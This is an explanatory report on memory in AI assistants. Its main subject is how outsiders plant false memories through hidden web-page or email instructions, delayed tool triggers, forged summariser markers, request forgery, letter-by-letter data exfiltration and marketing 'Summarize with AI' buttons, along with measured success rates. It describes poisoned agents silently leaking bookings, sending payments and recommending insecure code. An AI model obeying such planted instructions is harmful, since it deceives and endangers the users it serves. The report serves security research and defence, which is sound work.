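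OpenAI's summaries make the assistant more careful, while the locksmith's memory makes it less careful. A provider could allow only the first effect by letting history count against a risky request but never in its favour. A user with an invented past would then get no more help than a stranger, but neither would a real nurse or locksmith. A user whose history counted against them could also still open a new account.

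An assistant might also use history to notice that a request is out of character. If someone who has only asked about gardening suddenly wants help emptying a bank account, a thief may have stolen the login. This doesn't help against users who build misleading histories, because they do so to make the request look in character.

An assistant that remembers a danger may still respond badly to it. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) used histories donated by real users to simulate months of conversations with a mental health crisis halfway through. The quality of the assistant's support varied with the type of crisis, the course of the recovery and the user's communication style.

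An assistant can also hold a person's past against them for too long. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real mental health conversations, let reviewers use a user's past suicidal thoughts to interpret what the user says now, but they could raise a warning flag only if the current conversation also contained some sign of risk. *PReMind* (2026), which trains models to combine personal memories with hazards visible in a picture, also tests whether they avoid needless warnings.

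Models often bring up sensitive history unprompted. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) paired 2,400 ordinary requests with histories that each contained one sensitive disclosure, and scored how far each reply drew on the past uninvited, from 0 to 100. Without memory, the four models scored close to zero. With it, GPT-5.4-mini averaged between 9 and 27, depending on the memory system, and the other three averaged between 51 and 83. In one case, a user wanted ideas for a quiet Saturday that would help them feel like themselves again. The history mentioned painting and cycling, either of which would have been a suitable suggestion, but it also mentioned the user's gender transition, and the assistant suggested reconnecting with the LGBTQ community.

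## How have false memories been planted in commercial assistants?

Users can plant false memories in an assistant just by talking to it, but an outsider has to get text to the assistant some other way. Since 2024, security researchers have shown that outsiders can plant false memories in ChatGPT, Gemini and other commercial products. The researchers attacked test accounts or systems they had set up themselves, so their results show that such attacks are possible but are weak evidence of how often they happen. Microsoft has also found ordinary companies trying to plant flattering memories about themselves in strangers' assistants. As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of anyone losing money or coming to other harm because of a memory planted by an outsider.

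### ChatGPT in 2024

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, examined ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it. He found that hidden instructions in a web page could make ChatGPT save whatever the page's author wanted to memory. Because ChatGPT at that time read all its notes in every conversation, the attacker didn't have to make sure that a planted note would be retrieved.

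Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. The company closed the report, saying it concerned model safety, not security. In effect, OpenAI treated a planted memory as false or unwelcome model output rather than as a security breach.

In June he sent OpenAI a more alarming demonstration, which he later published on Embrace The Red as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time, the planted note was an instruction to add an image, which could be invisible, to every reply. The image's web address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the text of the conversation, so the ChatGPT app sent the text to the attacker whenever it tried to load the image. Because the note carried over into new chats, the attacker would keep receiving the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

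Rehberger had reported the image trick to OpenAI in April 2023. That December the company added a check on web addresses, but only to the web version of ChatGPT, and the Mac app came out the next year without it. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024 so that data could no longer leave this way. But a website or document could still write to ChatGPT's memory, as Rehberger pointed out when he disclosed the attack that month.

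OpenAI had stopped the attack from sending users' data out, but had not stopped it from planting false memories, which is the part most useful for deception. A false memory that gives the wrong bank details for a user's plumber can lead the user to pay the wrong account, even if no data reaches the attacker.

### Gemini's delayed trigger

Google had anticipated the simplest version of this attack, so Gemini generally wouldn't use sensitive tools, including the one that saved memories, while processing outside material. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025) describes how Rehberger got around this rule by making Gemini wait to save the memory until it had finished processing the material.

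Rehberger gave Gemini a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini end the summary with a friendly question and a note telling it to save certain facts if the user replied with an ordinary word such as "yes". When Rehberger answered yes, Gemini was replying to its user rather than processing a document, and it treated the save as his request. Its memory then recorded that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

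Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the general trick behind it. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low, although its product team might still fix it. The low likelihood rating is reasonable, because the victim had to open a hostile document, keep talking in the same chat and give the right sort of answer, and the planted instruction was visible in the summary. Gemini also displayed a notice whenever it saved a memory, with a link to the full list.

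The second judgement is harder to defend, because the impact depends on what the attacker writes. A false age does little damage, but a false drug allergy might do a lot.

Google's earlier response to this kind of attack resembled OpenAI's. According to the technology news site Techzine, Google had limited Gemini's ability to display links, which attackers could use to send data out. Once there was no known way to steal the data, Google took no further steps against the hidden instructions or the delayed trigger.

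### Poisoning a session summary

In Rehberger's attacks, the model that talked to the user also saved the memory. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, describes an attack on a separate model that writes the memories. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, targeted Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that businesses use to build their own assistants. At the end of each session, the separate model summarises what happened, and the summary becomes part of the assistant's instructions in that user's later sessions for up to a year.

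Unit 42 built a travel assistant on Bedrock and made a web page about national parks with text hidden in its code. When the user asked the assistant to read the page, the assistant gave a normal answer about parks. The hidden text had no visible effect on the conversation because Unit 42 had written it to target the summariser.

Two markers show the summariser where the conversation starts and ends. The web page contained forged copies of these markers, which made part of the page appear to be among the summariser's own instructions instead of in the conversation. The resulting summary listed the user's goals and the assistant's actions, as it should have, but also included an invented topic containing the attacker's instructions. Amazon's standard instructions told the summariser never to forget any detail of the conversation, which probably made it more likely to keep the planted text.

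Several days later in the scenario, the user returned to book a flight. The assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker's server. Even a user who checked every answer would have seen nothing wrong in either session.

Unit 42 showed its findings to Amazon before publishing them. Amazon replied that businesses could easily prevent the attack by turning on Bedrock's existing protections. Unit 42 agreed that these would stop this particular attack, and didn't consider the problem a flaw in Bedrock itself. Unit 42 had left Amazon's filter for prompt attacks switched off, so the demonstration applies to businesses that have done the same. A traveller who uses such an assistant has no obvious way to tell whether the filter is on.

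### Three more attacks on ChatGPT

Between October 2025 and January 2026, three security companies published new ways to write to ChatGPT's memory. The simplest for the attacker was an old kind of attack on websites called cross-site request forgery, which didn't require fooling a model. LayerX reported in October that a malicious web page could make a visitor's browser send a request to ChatGPT using the visitor's login. ChatGPT accepted the request as if it came from the user and stored the attacker's instructions.

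In LayerX's demonstration, the user later asked ChatGPT for help with a program, and ChatGPT added code that would download more code from a hostile server. ChatGPT included a warning, but LayerX thought it was easy to miss. The company reported the problem to OpenAI. It withheld the technical details to avoid helping criminals, which makes its claims hard to check. Its account doesn't mention a fix.

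Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November, describes seven weaknesses in ChatGPT. OpenAI used a second model, which identified itself as SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, which should have contained the damage if a page misled it. But SearchGPT passed its answer to ChatGPT, and that answer could also contain instructions.

Tenable's researchers left a comment containing hostile instructions on a blog they had created. SearchGPT read the blog, followed the comment and ended its answer with further instructions. ChatGPT then carried out these instructions, which came from a stranger's comment but looked like part of its own earlier reply. Instructions planted this way could, among other things, make ChatGPT save a memory.

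Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven weaknesses. Several of Tenable's demonstrations still worked on GPT-5, then the newest model, but it showed the memory attack only on the older GPT-4o.

The third company, Radware, found an attack it called ZombieAgent and reported it to OpenAI on September 26, 2025. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had by then restricted memory in two ways. ChatGPT couldn't use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, so it couldn't save a memory directly from a malicious email. It also wouldn't open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory.

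Both barriers had gaps. Files that the user shared could still change ChatGPT's memory, and a chat that began with memory could go on to use Gmail. Radware's file therefore planted two rules. The first was to look for an email with a particular subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The web addresses were in the email rather than in memory, so the second barrier didn't apply. The attacker could presumably also change the instructions later by sending another email, without changing the memory again.

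OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, 81 days after the first report. Radware doesn't explain which part of the chain OpenAI closed.

Tenable and Radware also had to get stolen data past OpenAI's checks on web addresses. Both prepared a separate address for each letter and had ChatGPT use them in the order that spelled out the data, so it never had to write a suspicious address itself. OpenAI had by then been trying to stop such leaks for about two years. Radware also showed that stopping them wouldn't be enough, by altering a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice. That attack didn't require any data to leave.

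### A coding assistant

In 2026, Cisco described MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers (Help Net Security's interview with the Cisco researcher Idan Habler, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, 2026). Claude Code keeps its memories in text files on the user's computer. In the version Cisco tested, the first 200 lines of these files went straight into the model's system prompt, the instructions that shape everything it does.

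The attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted source. Claude Code offered to install the software packages the project needed, and the user agreed. One package ran a script that overwrote the memory files for all the user's projects. The script also changed the user's settings so that memory would turn back on if the user turned it off.

Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it. They then planted bad security practices, presented as project rules. When they asked where to keep a secret key for an outside service, Claude Code gave no warning and recommended putting it directly in the program's source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it.

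Anthropic took the user's memories out of the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gave them less authority. It also told Cisco that it treats a computer's user and any script running under that user's name as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

Anthropic has a point, since a hostile script that can rewrite these files could do a lot of other damage. But most of that damage would be handled by ordinary security software, which looks for hostile programs, not for a sentence of bad advice in a notes file. Such a sentence could also affect projects unrelated to the package. Version 2.1.50 made it less powerful but didn't stop a script from writing it.

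### "Summarize with AI"

Microsoft's *That helpful "Summarize with AI" button?* (February 2026) describes real-world cases in which companies used buttons on their websites to plant memories in visitors' assistants, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Microsoft's team came across the practice while investigating other kinds of prompt injection, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026).

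Suppose someone reading a company's blog clicks a button that offers an AI summary. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Most major assistants allow this by accepting the text of a request in a web address. The request is to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source on its subject. The reader gets the summary and may never notice the instruction to remember.

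Here the outsider writes q, the request itself, whereas in attacks through web pages and documents an outsider normally controls only some of d, the material attached to the request. An assistant that ignores instructions in web pages might still obey this request, because it arrives in the user's name. Tenable found that ChatGPT submitted such requests automatically, so users who clicked had no chance to read them first.

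Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipes. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts Microsoft quotes are instructions to treat a site as an authority or to cite it in future. The most aggressive ones put a whole sales pitch into memory, including a list of the product's features.

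The companies needed little technical skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including one that supplies ready-made code for the buttons, and to website plugins that do the same job. Their makers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". Some of the 31 companies may have seen this as ordinary marketing, similar to trying to rank higher in a search engine.

A company normally earns a good reputation by treating customers well, or at least by getting other people to recommend it. For the reader, these prompts are more like a forged reference, because they put the recommendation directly into the assistant's memory, where it looks like the user's own opinion. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust the comments on it. If so, a company that only wanted more citations might also help a stranger who posts hostile instructions under one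 of its articles. Tenable posted such instructions under an article on its own blog.

Unlike most fraudsters, the companies used their own names, which they can't easily abandon. That should make them easy to deter, since a provider could trust a company less after catching it. But Microsoft withheld the names, so readers of the report couldn't hold the attempts against the companies. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* reports that Google's rules against search spam now also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, so Google could possibly penalise them.

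### What Microsoft counted

Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026) and many later articles repeated the figures of 50 prompts, 31 companies and 14 industries, which measure attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a company's claim, or how many users later got a different recommendation.

To see how much that leaves open, suppose 10,000 people click one company's button. Say the assistant saves the claim for 20% of them, half of those people later ask a question that brings it up, and it changes the answer a quarter of the time. Then

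10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 250

people get a different recommendation. If the assistant blocks the save, nobody does. In either case, Microsoft would have counted one prompt.

There is some evidence about the second step. Microsoft tried the technique with a fictional website on a popular assistant that it doesn't name, and the assistant's memories then listed the website as a trusted source. Microsoft also says that the technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant, no longer occurred. The companies may have kept using buttons that had stopped working, since they couldn't easily check what a visitor's assistant had stored.

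The count could also be too low. It covers only links that appeared in email, so it would miss a button that nobody had emailed a link to. Microsoft concluded that the practice was probably already widespread. The 31 companies it found had little in common except the tactic, though the search wasn't designed to estimate what share of companies with websites use it.

Microsoft opens its report with a hypothetical story in which a finance chief clicks on one of these buttons. Weeks later, the finance chief's assistant recommends a cloud provider, whose name Microsoft says is fictitious, and the company commits millions to a contract. Search Engine Journal retold the story in June 2026 as something that had happened, and added that the click came six weeks earlier. The other disasters in Microsoft's report, such as a small business that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency and fails, are also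 hypothetical.

### Have criminals used it?

The closest example to a criminal case involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people extend with add-ons called skills, which anyone can publish. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill named devinism that presents itself as the first AI religion. Its installer adds reminders to two files that OpenClaw reads every time it runs. Removing the skill may leave the reminders in place, so the agent could keep following them.

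Devinism was available to the public, so it was more than a laboratory test. But it was openly presented as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents, and VirusTotal doesn't report that it hurt anyone. The same method could plant an instruction to run commands without asking the user.

Other people published skills to make money, mostly using different methods. A second study by Unit 42 looked at OpenClaw's marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace's screening hadn't blocked. Two installed software that steals data from Macs, and another hid a similar program in a file too large for many scanners to check. A fourth got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the five as working through memory.

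The fifth skill shows why a criminal might not bother with memory. It was presented as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, and it fetched a list of about 60 products each time someone used it. It instructed the agent to always use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The result was much the same as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, but the publisher could change the recommendations at any time and didn't have to rely on the agent retrieving an old note.

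More demonstrations followed in the second half of 2026. In July, Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* ("One email, and your AI assistant is already lying to you"), described MEMGHOST, which planted false memories in OpenClaw with a single email and succeeded 49% of the time even against a model trained to ignore outside instructions. The same month, Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* covered GhostWriter, a similar attack from New Mexico State University. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, explained the threat for the security company Forcepoint, and TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered it in August and warned that some laboratory success rates may be optimistic. None of these four sources identified a victim.

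In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that attackers aren't yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples come from researchers, which gives organisations time to prepare. His view deserves some weight because people who work in security have some incentive to play up new threats.

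Planting a memory is more useful to an advertiser than to a thief. A thief who can get an agent to follow a hostile instruction will usually want the money or data at once, and saving the instruction for later adds a risk that the user will delete it or that the agent will never retrieve it. An advertiser can't know when the user will next go shopping, so it wants a recommendation already saved. This may be why legitimate businesses, rather than thieves, are the first group caught trying to plant memories in a large number of strangers' assistants. Whether the technique is in wide use therefore depends partly on whether those businesses count as attackers.

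Kasabji's view is less convincing because such attacks can be hard to notice. As he points out, a poisoned memory may leave no malware or stolen password for security software to find, and it can take effect weeks after the attacker has gone. A researcher who studied 2,614 simulated attacks with a colleague at the University of Calgary reports in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* that some of them looked like normal behaviour until late in the process. Users may not be able to find the planted entry either, since the summary ChatGPT now shows them can leave out things it remembers.

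The lack of known victims is better evidence that planted memories have rarely led to theft than that they have rarely led to bad advice. People notice when money disappears from their accounts, and banks and police investigate. If planted memories had caused many large thefts, someone would probably have traced at least one of them to its source by now, although an investigator might stop at the hostile email and never check the memory. But a freelancer whose assistant recommends the second-best invoicing software because of a planted memory has no reason to suspect anything, and nobody to report it to.

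Providers are better placed to find out. Microsoft has the wording of the 50 prompts and runs Copilot, so it could in principle search Copilot's saved memories for the same claims about the same companies. In its report, Microsoft gives customers a way to check which of their employees clicked on such links, but it doesn't say how many Copilot users had one of those claims in memory.

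## How often does a planted memory change what an assistant does?

Microsoft counted the prompts that companies had written, but couldn't say how many recommendations those prompts changed. Researchers who attack their own test systems can follow a false memory from the document that carries it to the answer it distorts. The attack has to get through three stages, the same write, retrieval and use that a true memory goes through. The chance of getting through all three is

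w × r × u

where w is the injection rate, the share of attempts that get the attacker's content into memory, and r is the retrieval rate, the share of those memories that come up in a later session. The last factor, u, is the usage rate, the share of retrieved memories that change the model's answer or action. An attack with an injection rate of 98% still succeeds less than 10% of the time if the software retrieves one planted memory in five and the model acts on half of those.

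A single high percentage can therefore mislead, and readers can easily lose track of which stage it describes. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory*, by Pulipaka and colleagues, gives an injection rate of 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and a range of 60% to 89% for agents' actions. That range is a usage rate, although the paper's introduction calls it a retrieval rate.

### Getting the memory saved

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant with it. The documents included news articles, court rulings, patents, program code and tweets. In 500 pairs, the attacker aimed to change what the assistant says by planting a false memory about the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coca-Cola or $47,000 of credit card debt. In the other 200, the attacker aimed to change what an agent does, for example by planting a supposed preference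 for leaving a clause about protective equipment out of job offers.

The researchers wanted one attack that would work with any document and any false memory. They had one model propose wordings and explain why they failed, with a smaller model as the target. About 200 rounds produced 30 promising candidates, and the researchers chose the best by testing them on two Claude models. The chosen wording makes the document appear to end, then continues as if the user were typing a request to save something. Unit 42 fooled Amazon's summariser in much the same way, using forged markers.

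Pulipaka and colleagues tried the attack on six models, with either the model itself or a separate memory manager saving the memories. The injection rates were:

| Model | Behaviour goals, model saves | Action goals, model saves | Behaviour goals, manager saves | Action goals, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
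| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

Claude often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. When the attack failed on the other models, they mostly just answered the question, so the user never learned about the attempt.

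The rates with a manager are lower because the manager saw only the user's request and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the attack first had to get the assistant to repeat the false claim. Even these rates may be high for this design, because the manager in the main test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the most permissive of five small models that the researchers later compared in that role. It saved the false memory 64% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

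Much of the difference between models in the table comes from the software around them, so the table should not be read as a ranking of the models themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed each company's setup, including its instructions, its memory tool and the way it presents documents, partly from leaked prompts. They then swapped the setups and repeated the attack on 100 pairs. GPT-5.5 had an injection rate of 97% in the ChatGPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 36% in its own setup to 77% in ChatGPT's. The attack is worded as a request to save something to the user's "bio", which is also the name of ChatGPT's memory tool, so it may have suited that setup better than the others. An attacker who tailored the wording to Claude or Gemini might have more success there.

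Whether an assistant saves a false memory depends heavily on how the planted text is worded. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 saved the false memory 97.5% of the time when the text explicitly asked it to, 72.5% when the text casually asked it to remember something, and 8% when the text only mentioned the supposed fact in passing. An older attack, which hides the claim in a fake customer review, worked on GPT-5.5 only about 4% of the time.

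The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of four live products. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. These attacks had already worked on the same models in the laboratory, so the results show that the laboratory copies were realistic, but they don't mean that Claude saves 96% of what attackers send it. If the live Claude saved 96% as many false memories as the laboratory version for every behaviour goal, its injection rate would be about 0.96 × 64%, or 62%.

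### Retrieving it and using it

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved too few of the action memories to study their later effects, so Pulipaka and colleagues put 400 false memories into the models' memory banks themselves and started new sessions without the original documents. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory and half were unrelated. For behaviour goals, for example, a model wrote conversations that touched on the memory's subject without revealing its content.

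Another model chose which memories to retrieve. Across the six models, the rates were:

| | Related requests | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour goals: retrieval rate | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Behaviour goals: usage rate | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Action goals: retrieval rate | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Action goals: usage rate | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A false memory related to the conversation looks like useful background. An agent that leaves the liability clause out of a job offer still produces a job offer, so it can help the attacker while appearing to do what the user asked. The locksmith's memory worked the same way. An instruction about job offers has no obvious place in a conversation about holiday plans, and models mostly ignored memories that didn't fit the conversation.

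The results were less reassuring when the software used embeddings to pick the 15 closest memories out of 40 to 60. It retrieved false memories about behaviour for 34% to 44% of unrelated requests, only a little more than the 25% to 38% expected from random picks. Picking only the five closest reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%. For action goals, however, the software retrieved the false memory for at least 98% of unrelated requests, even when it picked only five. Requests to an agent and false memories about an agent's work both read like instructions for a task, which probably placed their embeddings close together. In a product that shows the model every saved note, as early ChatGPT did, the retrieval rate is 100%.

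The usage rate depends on what counts as use. For conversations, a judge model scored the false memory's influence from 1 to 4, and any score above 1 counted as use. By that standard, GPT-5.5 used the memory in 54% of related conversations, but the memory materially shaped the answer in only 37%. An agent counted as using the memory if it attempted the harmful action.

Instructions to leak private data had among the lowest injection rates of the action goals, possibly because safety training makes models less likely to save them. Once in memory, though, they had the highest usage rate of any category in all six models. Agents followed them in 44% to 67% of sessions, counting related and unrelated requests together.

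### Multiplying the stages

For a related request, GPT-5.5's rates on behaviour goals give

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates on action goals give

0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04

An attack with a 99.8% injection rate changes about half of the relevant answers, and one with a 60% usage rate changes about 4% of actions.

These products combine results from separate tests, so they could mislead if the memories that are easiest to plant are also the easiest to use. Pulipaka and colleagues checked this by following the same memories through all three stages for five of the models. GPT-5.5 ended up doing what the attacker wanted in 58% of related conversations, which is reasonably close to the product of 50% given that there were only 100 conversations. Claude did so in 3% of related agent tasks. It saved only three of 100 false memories, and all three then worked, so the result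 shows little more than that the rate is low. Across the five models, the combined rate on related requests was 41% to 74% for behaviour goals and 3% to 66% for action goals. On unrelated requests, it never exceeded 1% and 5% respectively.

All these rates are for one attempt and one later request. An attacker who can try several wordings does a little better. Claude's rate rose from 3% to 8% when the researchers counted an attack as successful if any of their wordings worked.

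Several later requests matter more. The attacker has to get the memory saved only once, but each related request gives it another chance to do harm. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one success in k related requests would be

w × (1 − (1 − ru)ᵏ)

Over three related requests, the estimated chance that the attack works at least once is 87% for GPT-5.5 on behaviour goals and 6% for Claude on action goals. The true figures are probably lower, since a model that ignores a memory once may well ignore it again. Claude's figure cannot exceed its injection rate of 6.5%, however many requests follow, so blocking the save is especially valuable.

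### One poisoned email, many later tasks

In each of 93 runs in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an agent carried out three to 35 tasks in one area of work: office administration, travel, banking or Slack messages. Every task had its own session, and the agent could carry information forward only through memory. During the first task, the researchers added the attacker's text to one thing the agent read, such as an email. The text was meant to make the agent send $10 to a particular account in the banking runs and recommend a certain hotel in the travel runs.

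They reported two measures. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the attack works in at least one later task. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which it works. Suppose ten runs each have 20 later tasks, and the attack works in one task in each of four runs. Behavioural reach is then 40%, but task-level reach is four tasks in 200, or 2%. Neither measure counts the session in which the agent first reads the attacker's text, so both capture effects that come through memory.

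A simple attack on agents running GPT-5.6 Luna achieved behavioural reach of 15–46%, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. Yang and colleagues then had a second model improve the attack for each system, using a description of how the system stores and retrieves memories and feedback from trial runs in a separate environment. This raised behavioural reach to 30–71% and task-level reach from 8–21% to 9–46%.

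A high injection rate was again a poor predictor of the outcome. The memory system Graphiti stored at least part of the simple attack in 98% of runs, but the attack affected only 25% of them. Graphiti keeps the text of each session but answers searches with short facts it has extracted about how things are related. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the attack was in storage word for word, but the search results did not include it.

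For another system, Letta, the improvement came almost entirely from the last stage. The better attack raised the retrieval rate (here, the share of later sessions that retrieved some of the attacker's content) from 65% to 72%. Among those sessions, the attack's success rate rose from 24% to 64%.

The attack could also copy itself. An agent that obeyed the planted instruction might save a record of what it had done, which then became a second poisoned memory. With the simple attack, such copies appeared in 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned content, depending on the memory system, and with the improved attack, in 37% to 63%. Copies may also make the instruction more convincing, because a payment the agent has made before looks like normal practice. Deleting the original memory would not always end the attack.

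### What a full memory changes

In most of these runs, the agent's memory was empty when the attack arrived. A real assistant may already hold years of conversations, which it could retrieve instead of the planted memory. Yang and colleagues tested this with 31 longer runs that mixed tasks from all four areas, and they repeated each run with four different attacks. They ran the set once with an empty memory and once after loading about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation (roughly 500 messages).

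| Memory system | Later tasks affected: empty memory | Later tasks affected: earlier sessions | Runs affected: empty memory | Runs affected: earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

With the earlier sessions loaded, even the improved attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, but up to 45% of runs. Both maximums come from the system Memora, where the attack worked in about 138 of roughly 2,600 later tasks. Those 138 tasks were spread over 56 of the 124 runs, so an affected run typically had two or three affected tasks among many unaffected ones.

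Which measure matters depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who needs one large transfer cares about the 45%, because a single success may be enough. For an advertiser who hopes to influence every shopping question, the 5.3% is a better measure of the attack's value.

The earlier sessions made little difference to whether the attack got into memory. The agents' injection rates stayed above 95% with four of the systems and just under 50% with Mem0. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that existing memories had little effect on what most models saved. The dilution happened at retrieval, where Memora retrieved poisoned content in 74% of later sessions when it started empty, but 44% when it started with a history. Once retrieved, the content worked about as often as before, in 11% or 12% of sessions.

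Letta was the exception. Its retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack no longer worked at all. Letta always shows the model a small block of core memories. When memory started empty, the attack could get into that block and stay there, which may be why its effect hardly faded in runs of up to 60 tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to the block, so the attack seldom got in.

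A long history probably protects a user least on subjects it hardly covers. If an assistant's only record of the plumber's bank details is false, 50 conversations about documentaries and holidays won't stop the assistant from retrieving it when the next invoice arrives. The benign sessions in this experiment were ordinary chats, so they don't show how much a false memory would affect an assistant that also had true memories about the same thing. Relevance also mattered. With an empty memory, the attack on A-MEM worked in 22% of later tasks in the area it targeted but only 4% of those in other areas.

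### Why the studies disagree

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, report higher rates for GhostWriter, the New Mexico State attack, which arrives by email or calendar invitation. It planted a memory in 98% of attempts on average across five agent designs and four models, and it changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. The description of the test suggests that the 60% counts only cases where the agent retrieved the planted memory. If so, and if agents retrieved it 94% of the time, the average for two of the models, the attack would change behaviour in about 55% of all attempts.

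The high injection rate is unsurprising because agents of this kind save something from nearly every message they handle, so the attacker needs no trick to trigger the save. In one example, the agent reads an email saying that a colleague has a new address, stores this as a fact, and later sends the attacker a message meant for the colleague. This is almost exactly the false plumber's con, with an email address instead of bank details. The injection rate fell below 100% only for the designs that rewrite messages heavily before saving them.

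Two features of the experiment help explain why so many of these planted memories worked. The agents' memories held just five days of invented office work, so little else competed with the planted entry. The researchers also paired each attack with a later request chosen to trigger it. When Torres and colleagues planted a standard prompt injection not adapted for later retrieval, most agents stored it about as often, but it changed later behaviour in at most 17% of cases.

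ExpeL, which stores records of past attempts at tasks instead of facts, was less vulnerable. GhostWriter succeeded against it between 28% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. The agent seems to have treated a planted memory as one example among others, not as the truth.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, introduced a benchmark called MPBench and reported an average attack success rate of 50.46% on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They count an attack as successful once the false content is in memory, so their figure doesn't measure the same thing as the 50% calculated for GPT-5.5. The comparable figures are GhostWriter's 98% and GPT-5.5's 99.8%, which are both much higher.

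Part of the gap may come from the variety of attacks in MPBench. Some openly tell the agent to remember something. Others repeat a false claim across several documents so that a summary will treat it as important, or imitate the agent's own records of a successful task to get it to repeat the procedure. If an agent turns experience into reusable skills, an attacker can try to add an extra step to a task so that the step becomes part of the skill. The agents also differed from those in the other studies, and Dash and colleagues found that agents that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit.

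Success rates from 2025 are a poorer guide. MINJA, an influential attack from that year, relies on the attacker being able to talk to the agent directly and lead it, over several exchanges, to carry out and save a harmful plan. Torres and colleagues object that an attacker would normally need the user's login to do that to a personal assistant. In January 2026, other researchers criticised MINJA's results for depending on idealised conditions. The attack might still threaten an agent whose memory is shared by many people, which MPBench doesn't cover.

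Every study also takes two things for granted: that the agent reads the poisoned text, and that a suitable request follows. Suppose that 10,000 people ask an assistant to summarise a poisoned product review, and that the assistant behaves like GPT-5.5 did with behaviour goals. If half of them later ask one question about that kind of product, the attack changes

10,000 × 0.5 × 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 2,500

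answers. If only one in 100 ever asks, it changes about 50. The laboratory rates are the same in both cases, and nobody has published how often real users ask the question an attacker is waiting for.

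## Which defences keep the history and keep out the attacker?

An assistant without memory can't have its memory poisoned, so a defence should be judged by how many attacks it stops without losing information the assistant should keep. A defence can act when the assistant saves a memory, while the memory is stored, or when the assistant reads it again. Blocking a false memory before it is saved is the most valuable, but the software also has the least information at that point, since a false sentence about the user's travel agent can look exactly like a true one.

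### Blocking the save

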